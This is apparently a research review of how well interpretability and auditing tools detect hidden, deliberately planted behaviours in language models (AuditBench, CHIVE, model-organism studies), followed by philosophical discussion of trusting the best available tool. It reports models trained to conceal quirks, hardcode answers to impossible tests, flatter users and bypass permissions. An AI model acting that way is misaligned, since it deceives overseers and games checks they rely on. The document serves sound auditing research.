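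The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One target writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are recognisable as evidence if one already knows the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Agents also misread evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries directly described how another target grows more and more enthusiastic, but agents took this for sycophancy.

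A stand-alone score is therefore an unreliable guide to uplift, particularly if the judge knows the answer. The gap also depends on the agent as much as on the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and the team thinks the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve. A better agent might ignore the false confessions, or make better use of a hint about programming contests. Anyone who wants to use these rankings with a stronger agent would have to rerun the comparison.

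### What ten guesses do to the score

A run counts as a success if any of its ten predictions is right. Only one behaviour was planted, so even a successful run can consist mostly of wrong answers. If every run ended with ten distinct predictions, and every successful run had exactly one right, about one prediction in 17 would be right with the best tool and one in 28 with chat alone. That may be fine for an auditor who can easily check ten leads. But the best tool's 58.0% can't be compared with the 12–15% for natural language autoencoders, where each run produced one report.

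With ten guesses, some could also be correct without any information from the target. To know how many, we would need a null baseline, which is the score of a guesser who has never had access to the model. AuditBench doesn't have one, since the agent can chat with the target in all 13 configurations and the stand-alone tests always supply some tool output.

The null could be well above zero. Four of the 14 behaviours are flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, encouraging emotional attachment and self-promotion, which an experienced auditor might guess of any chatbot. Suppose a guesser always names these four and never hits any of the others. It would score 4/14, or 29%, without sending a message. Taking that as the null and 100% as the ceiling, the normalised score is 0.10 for chat alone and 0.41 for the best tool:

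$$\frac{35.5 - 28.6}{100 - 28.6} \approx 0.10, \qquad \frac{58.0 - 28.6}{100 - 28.6} \approx 0.41 .$$

The real null may be much lower, because the judge is instructed to reject vague predictions, and the agent with chat alone missed the regulation sceptic in 15 of 16 runs despite having ten guesses in each. The choice of null doesn't affect the 22.5-point difference between the two configurations, but it does affect how to interpret the 35.5%. If the null is low, ordinary chat finds about a third of hidden behaviours. If it is high, ordinary chat finds hardly any beyond the obvious ones.

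The missing baseline would be easy to measure by running the same agent on the original Llama and grading its ten predictions against each of the 14 behaviours. An experiment in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that some predictions would match. An auditor read 50 answers from an untrained Llama-70B and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. The auditor concluded "none" in only 8% of cases, and typically described an imaginary goal of maximising user engagement. The prompt had forbidden the model to deny having a goal, so ordinary audits should produce fewer false alarms. But the imaginary goal is close enough to AuditBench's emotional attachment behaviour that a judge might count it as a hit. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, since it tells the agent that every target has a planted behaviour.

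The ceiling may be below 100%, because nobody can observe a behaviour that a target hardly ever shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, against preregistered criteria, and only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to use. The 56 Llama models in the main results all show their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama does, but some could still show them too seldom for an agent to notice.

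### How the behaviour got into the model

Results for white-box tools already differed across AuditBench's four groups of targets. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) studied how far such results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods, each tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it. SAEs gave too little signal to include in the main results.

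Even when two models had the same quirk at matched strength, a tool could do well on one and badly on the other. No training method consistently made quirks easy to detect. The ranking of the methods rarely carried over from one quirk to another, and it sometimes changed with the base model. Using a different source of training data for the same quirk also shifted the scores, but shuffling the data had little effect, so the differences are probably not training noise.

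Two more realistic ways of planting a quirk tended to hide it better. One includes the quirk in the model's ordinary post-training data instead of adding a separate stage at the end. For essentially every quirk, activation oracles and steering scored lowest or second lowest on these models. The other is distillation, which trains a fresh model on the answers of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data leaves traces because its style is odd, and that distilled models lack these traces because they learn from ordinary-looking answers. Mixing in unrelated data is meant to have a similar effect, but it was unreliable. When quirk data and other data were mixed in equal amounts, as AuditBench does for its transcripts,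 the oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

A tool can also look weak because training damaged the target model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-analysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They list AuditBench among the suites that report only how strongly the planted behaviour shows. However, in the current version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report a check of three targets, which kept 95.4% of the original model's score on instruction-following tests.

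The team produced that version because 11.2% of the examples in the data for the stronger concealment training mistakenly taught the model to write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. The score for chat alone, about 37% in the March announcement, is now 35.5%. Later work had already used the earlier figures. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 other models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own planted behaviour. It scored 59% on AuditBench, against 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. The best of the original tools now scores 58.0%, so the adapter would have to be run on the corrected models to show whether it still leads.

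A ranking of auditing tools therefore depends partly on the mix of target models. White-box tools would have looked helpful if AuditBench had included only its document-trained models with weaker concealment, while almost no tool would have helped if it had included only its hardest group. The black-box tools may benefit from the training methods as well. Having the target continue raw text works best on models trained on documents, and the tool that exposed the bias towards Anthropic worked because the target reproduced the kind of users in its training data. If a behaviour arose without such concentrated data, both kinds of tool might lose the clues they rely on. *The Model Organism Lottery* can't show which would lose more, because it compared only white-box tools, on models with about a billion parameters.

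Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, including distillation, and matched for the strength of the behaviour. AuditBench varies the training but doesn't match the strength, so document-trained models may be easier to audit partly because they show their behaviours more. This difference in strength doesn't bias a comparison of two tools on the same models, so the uplifts within each group are AuditBench's most dependable figures.

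## CHIVE: the same tools on behaviour nobody planted

Researchers had trained a behaviour or motive into every target in the last two sections. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that help with such targets also help with odd behaviour that nobody planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds strange answers from ordinary models and works out by experiment which part of the prompt causes them. Three kinds of tool that read activations did not improve results on these cases.

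### Explanations as predictions

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's behaviour, so CHIVE tests explanations indirectly. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, a property called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the explanation has described the model correctly, even though the model is wrong about penguins.

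Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their own answers. Language models then wrote related questions, and crowd workers inferred from each explanation how the model would answer them. The main score was

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right],$$

where $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ is the answer that people infer, and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Muslims don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make them more accurate.

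As a check on the test itself, the team forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the score does separate normal explanations from bad ones. But a precision of 80% doesn't show how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Later studies measure this directly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor $P$ guess the model's answer to a changed question $x'$ twice:

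$$\hat y^{(1)} = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat y^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x').$$

The predictor sees the original question $x$ and answer $y$ both times, but sees the explanation $e$ only the second time. Any improvement in its predictions is the explanation's uplift. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with human users and language-model judges. CHIVE's test also has this form, but replaces $e$ with the output of an interpretability tool.

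### From an odd answer to a true or false claim

For its evaluation data, CHIVE draws 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to check whether a response shows the behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, draws 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion. The investigation costs about $1.90.

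In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that defined `randomNum(max, min)` as `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses (87%). When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 (3%). With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was 57%. With the rest of the script removed, it was 93%, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

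The team turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was at most 15, and dropped it otherwise. The gap leaves room for sampling error, since the difference between two rates measured on 30 responses each can have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying.

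Three filters removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent could not reproduce. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained. The main result was the same without the filters.

### No uplift from three tools

The predictor is an agent that reads a transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has nothing else. In the others, it can make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It asks the oracle questions about a stretch of the transcript. With the NLA or the SAE, it picks up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returns a description of the activation at each token, and the SAE returns the labels of the 15 most active features.

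The table gives the AUROC for Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help on a second target, Qwen3-8B. With 1,294 claims, a gain of 0.03 for Gemma would probably have been visible, but a very small one could have been missed.

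Karvonen and colleagues put more effort into the tools than into the baseline. They varied the number of calls and the tokens per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings. The sweeps changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Weak tuning of the tools is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The predictor did use the tools' output. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "no effect". Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall accuracy works out at about 73% without the NLA and 72% with it, with about 70 wrong answers corrected and about 100 correct answers made wrong.

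A different mix of claims could have made this bias look like success. If only one edit in ten had mattered, the same rates would give an accuracy of 79% with the NLA and 74% without it. Yet the predictor would be no better at telling true claims from false ones, and always answering "no effect" would score 90%. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on how the predictor ranks true claims against false ones.

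### Why the tools did not help

Sometimes a tool supplied a fact that the transcript lacked. Gemma had explained a piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising, when it was an artefact left by a decompiler. The claim was that Gemma would give the same explanation if shown only the snippet. The NLA's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. In an early run, the predictor's estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.72, and the claim was true.

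In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The name appeared nowhere else in the transcript, and from the transcript alone the predictor gave a 0.56 probability that changing the default would affect the lookup. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

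To find out why such wins were not more common, the team had Opus 4.8 read the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but those the predictor selected stated that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6%). Searching every token of the transcripts raised this only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of descriptions was not the main reason.

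Requiring an explicit statement of cause is strict, since a hint could be enough. Supporting hints turned up for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The hints alone predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to that predictor's estimates changed its AUROC by only 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated information a reader could already see in the transcript.

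These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument that NLAs identify activations without explaining them. They also fit a principle that Denamganaï derives from his theory of monitoring: a monitor with white-box access can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on questions the transcript leaves open. The transcripts leave CHIVE's claims partly open, but the tools' outputs did not resolve what remained.

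Planted behaviours are easier to investigate because they often leave something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. In an auditing game, for example, a mention of reward-model biases stands out when the user has asked for a recipe. In CHIVE, the cause is part of the prompt and the behaviour is part of the answer, so looking for something out of place finds nothing. An NLA finds a planted motive in 12–15% of runs, more often than other tools do, but this is poor evidence that it can explain everyday mistakes.

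### What the test left out

The predictors could read the target's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar methods because each label comes from an intervention. A predictor that could change the prompt could run the experiment, and one that could change activations could approximate it. The null result therefore does not apply to methods that test an explanation by intervening on the model.

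For the same reason, nobody needs an interpretability tool to answer CHIVE's questions. Running the edited prompt 30 times takes little compute and gives the answer almost directly. The evaluation is a proxy for cases where no such experiment is available. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because researchers can only score a tool on questions with known answers, but the tools are most valuable where nobody can check their answers.

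How much the failure matters depends on how closely the proxy resembles those cases. In their August announcement, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. Auditors also often use the tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as the claim in Anthropic's published safety reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate.

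But such claims often suggest a counterfactual. The belief about permissions is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass was wrong. CHIVE tests that kind of inference, and the announcement concludes that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". This caveat applies less to claims that a model represented some idea. The announcement also notes that most of the case studies in the safety reports don't compare the tools with someone who only read the transcript, so it is hard to know what the tools added.

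Sam Marks, who supervised the project, gave his own view in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement. He considered the test fair and lowered his opinion of the tools, but he had never thought it was the best setting for them. He expects them to be more useful where behavioural tests are hard to build. For example, to find out whether a model held back from serious harm only because it suspected a test, researchers would need a scenario that gives the model a chance to do serious harm and still looks real to the model.

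One of his examples shows why he thought the tools could have helped anyway. A model asked to pick from a list of shows chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's fame. Moving the show from the top of the list to the end cut this to 4 of 30. An activation-reading tool might have revealed that the position stood out to the model. A commenter suggested that many such habits come directly from patterns in the training data, which would leave little processing for a tool to detect.

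Another defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the early Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The team knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. Still, anyone who credits a tool with suggesting a hypothesis should compare it with this kind of guessing. The comparison doesn't cover other uses, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for something worth investigating.

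### How much was left to find

A tool cannot add much if the transcript already contains nearly all the usable information. If the ceiling is a perfect score, Opus 4.8's baseline of 0.814 covers 63% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. If some edits have effects that nobody could predict without running them, and the true ceiling is 0.83, the baseline covers 95%. Karvonen and colleagues say that the ceiling is unknown.

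Their training experiments suggest that some improvement was still possible. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On the filtered claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 and 0.033. The gain probably came from learning how the target tends to behave rather than from introspection, because Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did.

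*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about introspection. It trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, partly with data from CHIVE's method. On tests such as detecting flattery and cheating, this model averaged an AUROC of 0.907, while a different model reading the transcripts scored 0.828 and an activation oracle 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that sharing weights with the target helps. But both did worse than the transcript reader, which had no such training, so their scores may not show how well a well-trained outside model could do.

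The strength of the reader also matters. CHIVE's predictors were all much more capable than its targets, and may have inferred from the text what a weaker reader would have needed a tool to find. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text for almost every wording of the question. Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B with either.

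The same pattern appeared when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong models. An auditor of a frontier model can't use a far more capable model as the reader, so CHIVE may underestimate how much the tools would help there. Repeating the test with predictors no stronger than the target would help show whether it does.

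Better tools might also change the result, but the first attempt is not encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and by penalising false claims. Most of their scores rose, but not the one for whether the NLA's descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which is a narrow version of CHIVE's question. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't raise that score either. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions of activations won't help much with such questions, and researchers will have to intervene on the model or study its weights.

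## How to weigh a weak method that has no better rival

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor in CHIVE, it scored higher with the activation oracle than with the NLA or the SAE, but slightly higher still with no tool. A method's lead over its rivals is therefore a reason to choose it over them, but doesn't show that using it is better than using no tool.

### The seven cases side by side

The last column of the table gives what happened when researchers added rivals or conditions that the original ranking had left out.

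| Case | Null baseline | Best rival | Ceiling | Did the lead survive a wider comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons | Correlation of about 0 | Human-written explanations, which scored higher | 1, or less with an imperfect simulator | Mostly not. Neurons chosen by explanation rarely changed answers more often than random ones |
| Loss recovered by the GPT-4 SAE | Activations set to zero | A smaller model, trained normally | The intact model | There was no lead to test, but 98.2% turned out to equal a tenth of the training compute |
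| SAEs for detection and steering | AUROC of 0.5 for detection | Linear probes and prompting | Nearly 1 for harmful requests | Not for known concepts. Discovery is largely untested |
| Saliency maps | Pixels deleted at random | Other saliency maps | Unknown | For a few methods only |
| NLAs in the auditing game | Not measured | Other tools, under 3% | Not measured | Yes without training data, no once agents could search the pretraining data |
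| White-box tools in AuditBench | Not measured | Scaffolded prompting, 58.0% | Possibly below 100% | No |
| Activation-reading tools in CHIVE | AUROC of 0.5 | The transcript alone, 0.814 | Unknown | There was no lead |

This report includes these cases because the verdict on each depends on the comparison, so they can't show how often a method's lead disappears in interpretability as a whole. The numbers usually missing are a null baseline, which neither auditing benchmark has, and the ceiling, which is unknown in most rows.

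### Developing, looking for leads and relying

A laboratory might use a table like this to decide whether to keep developing a method, whether to use it to find leads that someone will check, or whether to base a safety claim on it. A mistake would have different consequences in each case, so each decision should require different evidence.

A laboratory that wrongly keeps developing a method loses researchers' time and some compute. To justify continuing, it needs evidence that the method's output depends on the target model, which means beating a real null baseline, and some reason to think that people can remove the cause of the low score. A saliency map that hardly changes when every weight is random fails the first requirement. SAEs that lacked features for refusing harmful requests met the second, because training on chat data supplied the features. The method doesn't have to beat its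 rivals yet, but the possibility of improvement isn't enough by itself, because the same people could be working on something else.

An auditor who follows a false lead loses the time it takes to check it. The tool's value therefore depends on how often it produces a true lead in cases like the auditor's own, how many false leads come with it, and how both figures compare with the best alternative. A low success rate can be fine. When the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian, Anthropic's team could check the training data, and the faulty data was there whether or not any one description was accurate. The rate of false alarms is the evidence most often missing, and neither auditing benchmark measures it.

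A safety claim is different because people act on it without a further check. Suppose the claim is that a model has no hidden motive, and the evidence is that a tool found none. Let $\pi$ be the share of such models that have a hidden motive, $s$ the share of those that the tool catches, and $f$ the share of sound models in which it raises a false alarm. Then

$$P(\text{motive} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

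With $\pi = 0.5$ and no false alarms, a tool that catches 14% lowers the probability from 50% to 46% when it finds nothing, as in the first section. Ten fully independent NLA runs, with a perfect judge of the reports, would catch 75% and lower it to 20%. A tool must catch about 95% to lower the probability below 5%, and about 99% to lower it below 1%. The formula doesn't include the rival's score, so a tool with $s = 0.14$ gives the same weak reassurance whether the next best tool catches 13% or nothing.

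The value of $s$ also has to come from faults that resemble the real ones, because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that detection rates change with how researchers plant a behaviour. Claims about why a model did something also need an experiment that changes the supposed cause. None of the methods in the table currently has the evidence for either kind of claim.

### "Nothing works better, so use this"

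People rarely write this argument out in full. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The task matters, so someone should attempt it.
2. Attempting it means using one of the known tools.
3. This tool scores higher than the other known tools.
4. The tool with the highest score does more good than harm.
5. Therefore, use this tool.

Premise 2 is false whenever people can do the task without a tool, and they usually can. In AuditBench, one of the steering tools made the agent less successful than it was with chat alone. If every other tool had been even worse, that steering tool would have ranked first, and auditors would still have done better without it. People working without a tool usually still do something, such as reading the transcript or asking a language model for five likely causes. In CHIVE's small test, asking a language model was enough to recover the causes that NLAs had revealed.

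Premise 4 fails if a wrong output does more harm than no output. When a tool returns nothing, the auditor at least knows that they don't have an answer. A fluent, specific but false description can end an investigation early or send it in the wrong direction, as the steered models' false confessions did in AuditBench. This is a particular worry with methods that answer in English, because a wrong answer reads just like a correct one.

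Premise 3 is often true but isn't very informative, because the known rivals may be few and weak. If the only other tool scores 1%, a new one can lead with almost any score. SAEs, for instance, long competed only with other SAEs.

Sometimes all the premises hold. If a model's release is a day away, an auditor has a few spare hours and the checks take little effort, running the best known tool is a sensible use of those hours. This justifies running the tool, but it gives no reason to believe its results.

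### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a closely related inference. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation (the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction*, 2011), is on many accounts a basic form of scientific reasoning. In the standard version, as Dellsén describes it in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, a person infers a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any other available hypothesis.

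The word "available" is where Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), attacked it. The rule, he wrote, "only selects the best among the historically given hypotheses". Nobody can compare these with the hypotheses that no one has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false. So a person who moves from "best of this set" to "true" must already believe that the truth is probably somewhere in the set. If $X$ is the set and $h$ the best hypothesis in it,

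$$P(h \text{ is true}) = P(\text{truth is in } X) \times P(h \text{ is true} \mid \text{truth is in } X) .$$

Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone has already proposed the truth and, if someone has, an 80% chance that the comparison picks it out. The winner then has a 32% chance of being true, however clearly it beat the others, because the comparison determines only the 80% figure.

The objection applies to interpretability at two levels. The best available tool is only the best of those people happen to have built, and the best explanation of a network's behaviour is only the best of those proposed so far. Researchers have already proposed three explanations in turn for the small networks trained on group operations.

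One of the three replies van Fraassen considered is that people have a natural talent for thinking of the right hypotheses. He answered that evolution can only have selected for past success, while a new theory has to succeed in the future. Interpretability researchers have their own reasons to be modest about this talent. For example, two teams expected SAE features to improve probes, but the features didn't.

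Another reply is that people sometimes have to choose. He agreed, but denied that a forced choice shows belief. In an example he took from William James, a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night exposed, and either would probably kill her. She may jump with very little confidence that she will make it. An auditor who uses the best available tool under a deadline is in a similar position, and nobody should later cite the choice as a sign of confidence in the tool.

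The most modest reply is that beating its rivals makes a hypothesis more likely to be true, but not certain. Van Fraassen objected that any evidence has many possible explanations at least as good as the current best, most of them never formulated. They contradict each other, so most are false. If we know only that ours belongs to this class, we should treat it as a random member and think it improbable. He admitted that he thought something was wrong with this argument, but said that his diagnosis belonged to a theory of knowledge in which inference to the best explanation isn't a rule at all. The modest reply seems right for interpretability methods, though limited. Beating a rival is some evidence of a method's quality, but how much depends on how good the rival was.

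Dellsén divides later responses into those that reformulate the inference and those that call the objection fallacious, incoherent or misguided. One response of the second kind is that any form of inference can lead to a false conclusion when it starts from poor material, so it's unfair to blame this one. Even if that is right, someone still has to find out whether the material is poor.

Other philosophers have replied by suggesting where the missing information could come from. Stathis Psillos argued that scientists' background knowledge rules out most hypotheses before any comparison starts. Peter Lipton argued that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if their background theories are mostly true. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, replied to Psillos that even if the best of all explanations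 were generally true, people choose only among those they have thought of, so the inference still needs an extra premise. Interpretability has little of the background knowledge that Psillos and Lipton relied on, because it has no established theory of how trained networks compute that would rule out most explanations in advance.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead accepts that a person may infer the best explanation only with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means fairly late in an inquiry. This restriction also suits tools. A method's lead means little when its only rivals are earlier versions of the same method, and much more after people who wanted a rival to win have tried the easy alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues' work on baselines moved SAE probing from the first stage to the second.

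Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, goes further and denies that a person's reasons for believing an explanation depend on how it ranks against others. That is close to the case for an absolute standard. Trust in a clean audit would have to come from the tool's record of catching faults, and the tool's rank adds nothing to that record.

### Accepting and pursuing

People may still have good reason to work on the best of a bad lot. Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. Laudan bases acceptance on how many important problems a research tradition has solved compared with its rivals, and pursuit on its rate of progress. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, he suggests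 that pursuing a tradition is rational if the problem-solving effectiveness of its theories is rising faster than that of any rival. Galileo's physics in its early years explained much less than Aristotle's did, but it was solving new problems quickly, so a physicist could reasonably work on it before having reason to accept it.

Van Fraassen makes a similar point about careers. Descartes and Newton spent their lives on theories that turned out to be false, and few would call those lives wasted. So basing a research programme on a theory doesn't show that the scientist believes it. Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, builds an account of inference to the best explanation on this idea. On this account, a hypothesis that would explain a lot if true is above all one worth investigating. Nyrup therefore doesn't have to show that better explanations are more likely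 to be true, the step van Fraassen had attacked.

Continuing to develop an interpretability method is a case of pursuit, so a weak method can be worth developing even if nobody should trust it. But Laudan's criterion is hard to apply, because the rate of progress depends on what counts as a problem. SAE designs, for instance, improved at reconstruction but barely improved as inputs to probes, so a laboratory would have invested more if it measured reconstruction and stopped if it measured probe performance. A new method such as the NLA has almost no record for calculating a rate. Von Eckardt criticised the criterion with cognitive science in mind, when that field was also young and disputed.

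Laudan's notion of acceptance doesn't help with safety claims either. It is comparative, so the best of several poor options would qualify. He also separates acceptance from belief, and in *Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to his critics, he calls it a mistake to make a theory's acceptability depend on grounds for believing it true. That may suit a physicist choosing a framework for calculations, but a laboratory that tells the public its model has no hidden motive is asking people to believe the claim, so it needs grounds for thinking the claim is true.

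### A rule for using a tool

Looking for leads falls between pursuit and belief, and a simple calculation covers most of it. Let $p$ be the number of true finds that a tool is expected to produce, $B$ the benefit of each after paying for the check, $q$ the expected number of false leads, $C$ the cost of checking one, and $R$ the cost of running the tool. Use the tool if

$$pB - qC - R \; > \; \max_a \left( p_a B - q_a C - R_a \right),$$

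where $a$ ranges over every alternative, including no tool. If the alternative is not to look at all, its sum is zero. Nyrup treats the choice of hypotheses to pursue in the same spirit, with decision-theoretic models based on what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called the economy of research.

The figures in these two examples are invented. In the first, a laboratory audits a model before release. A true report saves the laboratory $50,000 in later repairs, and a false one takes $2,000 of staff time to dismiss. Each run produces one report, which is true 13% of the time with the weak tool and 3% of the time with its best rival.

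In the second case, a company monitors 100,000 ordinary conversations, ten of which contain the behaviour it is looking for. Finding one is worth 5,000 dollars, and checking a flagged conversation costs 20 dollars. The weak tool again catches 13% of the conversations that contain the behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. A keyword filter catches 3% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

| Use and tool | Value of true finds | Cost of false leads | Running cost | Net, in dollars |
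|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, weak tool | 0.13 × 50,000 = 6,500 | 0.87 × 2,000 = 1,740 | 500 | +4,260 |
| Audit, best rival | 0.03 × 50,000 = 1,500 | 0.97 × 2,000 = 1,940 | 200 | −640 |
| Monitoring, weak tool | 1.3 × 5,000 = 6,500 | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 1,000 | −14,500 |
| Monitoring, keyword filter | 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 100 | +400 |
| Either, no tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the audit, the weak tool makes money even though it is wrong in seven runs out of eight. It only has to beat using no tool, since the rival loses money. In monitoring, the same lead in detection is worthless because the false flags cost three times as much as the correct flags bring in. The weak tool would be a better choice than the keyword filter only if it flagged fewer than about 0.26% of innocent conversations.

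The audit figures assume that every model has a fault. If only some do, and every report on a sound model is false, the tool breaks even when 37% of models have a fault and loses money below that. Success rates from games in which every target has a fault are therefore an incomplete guide to practice.

The rule also ignores false reassurance. If a clean result leads the staff to skip another check, the harm from whatever they miss should count against the tool, and for a dangerous fault that harm could outweigh everything else in the table. And the rule compares tools one at a time. A weak tool can be worth adding if it finds faults the strong one misses, so the fair test compares the two together with the strong one alone. Most of these quantities are guesses in practice, but even rough guesses show which of them matters most. In both examples, the false leads matter at least as much as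 the success rate that papers usually report.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

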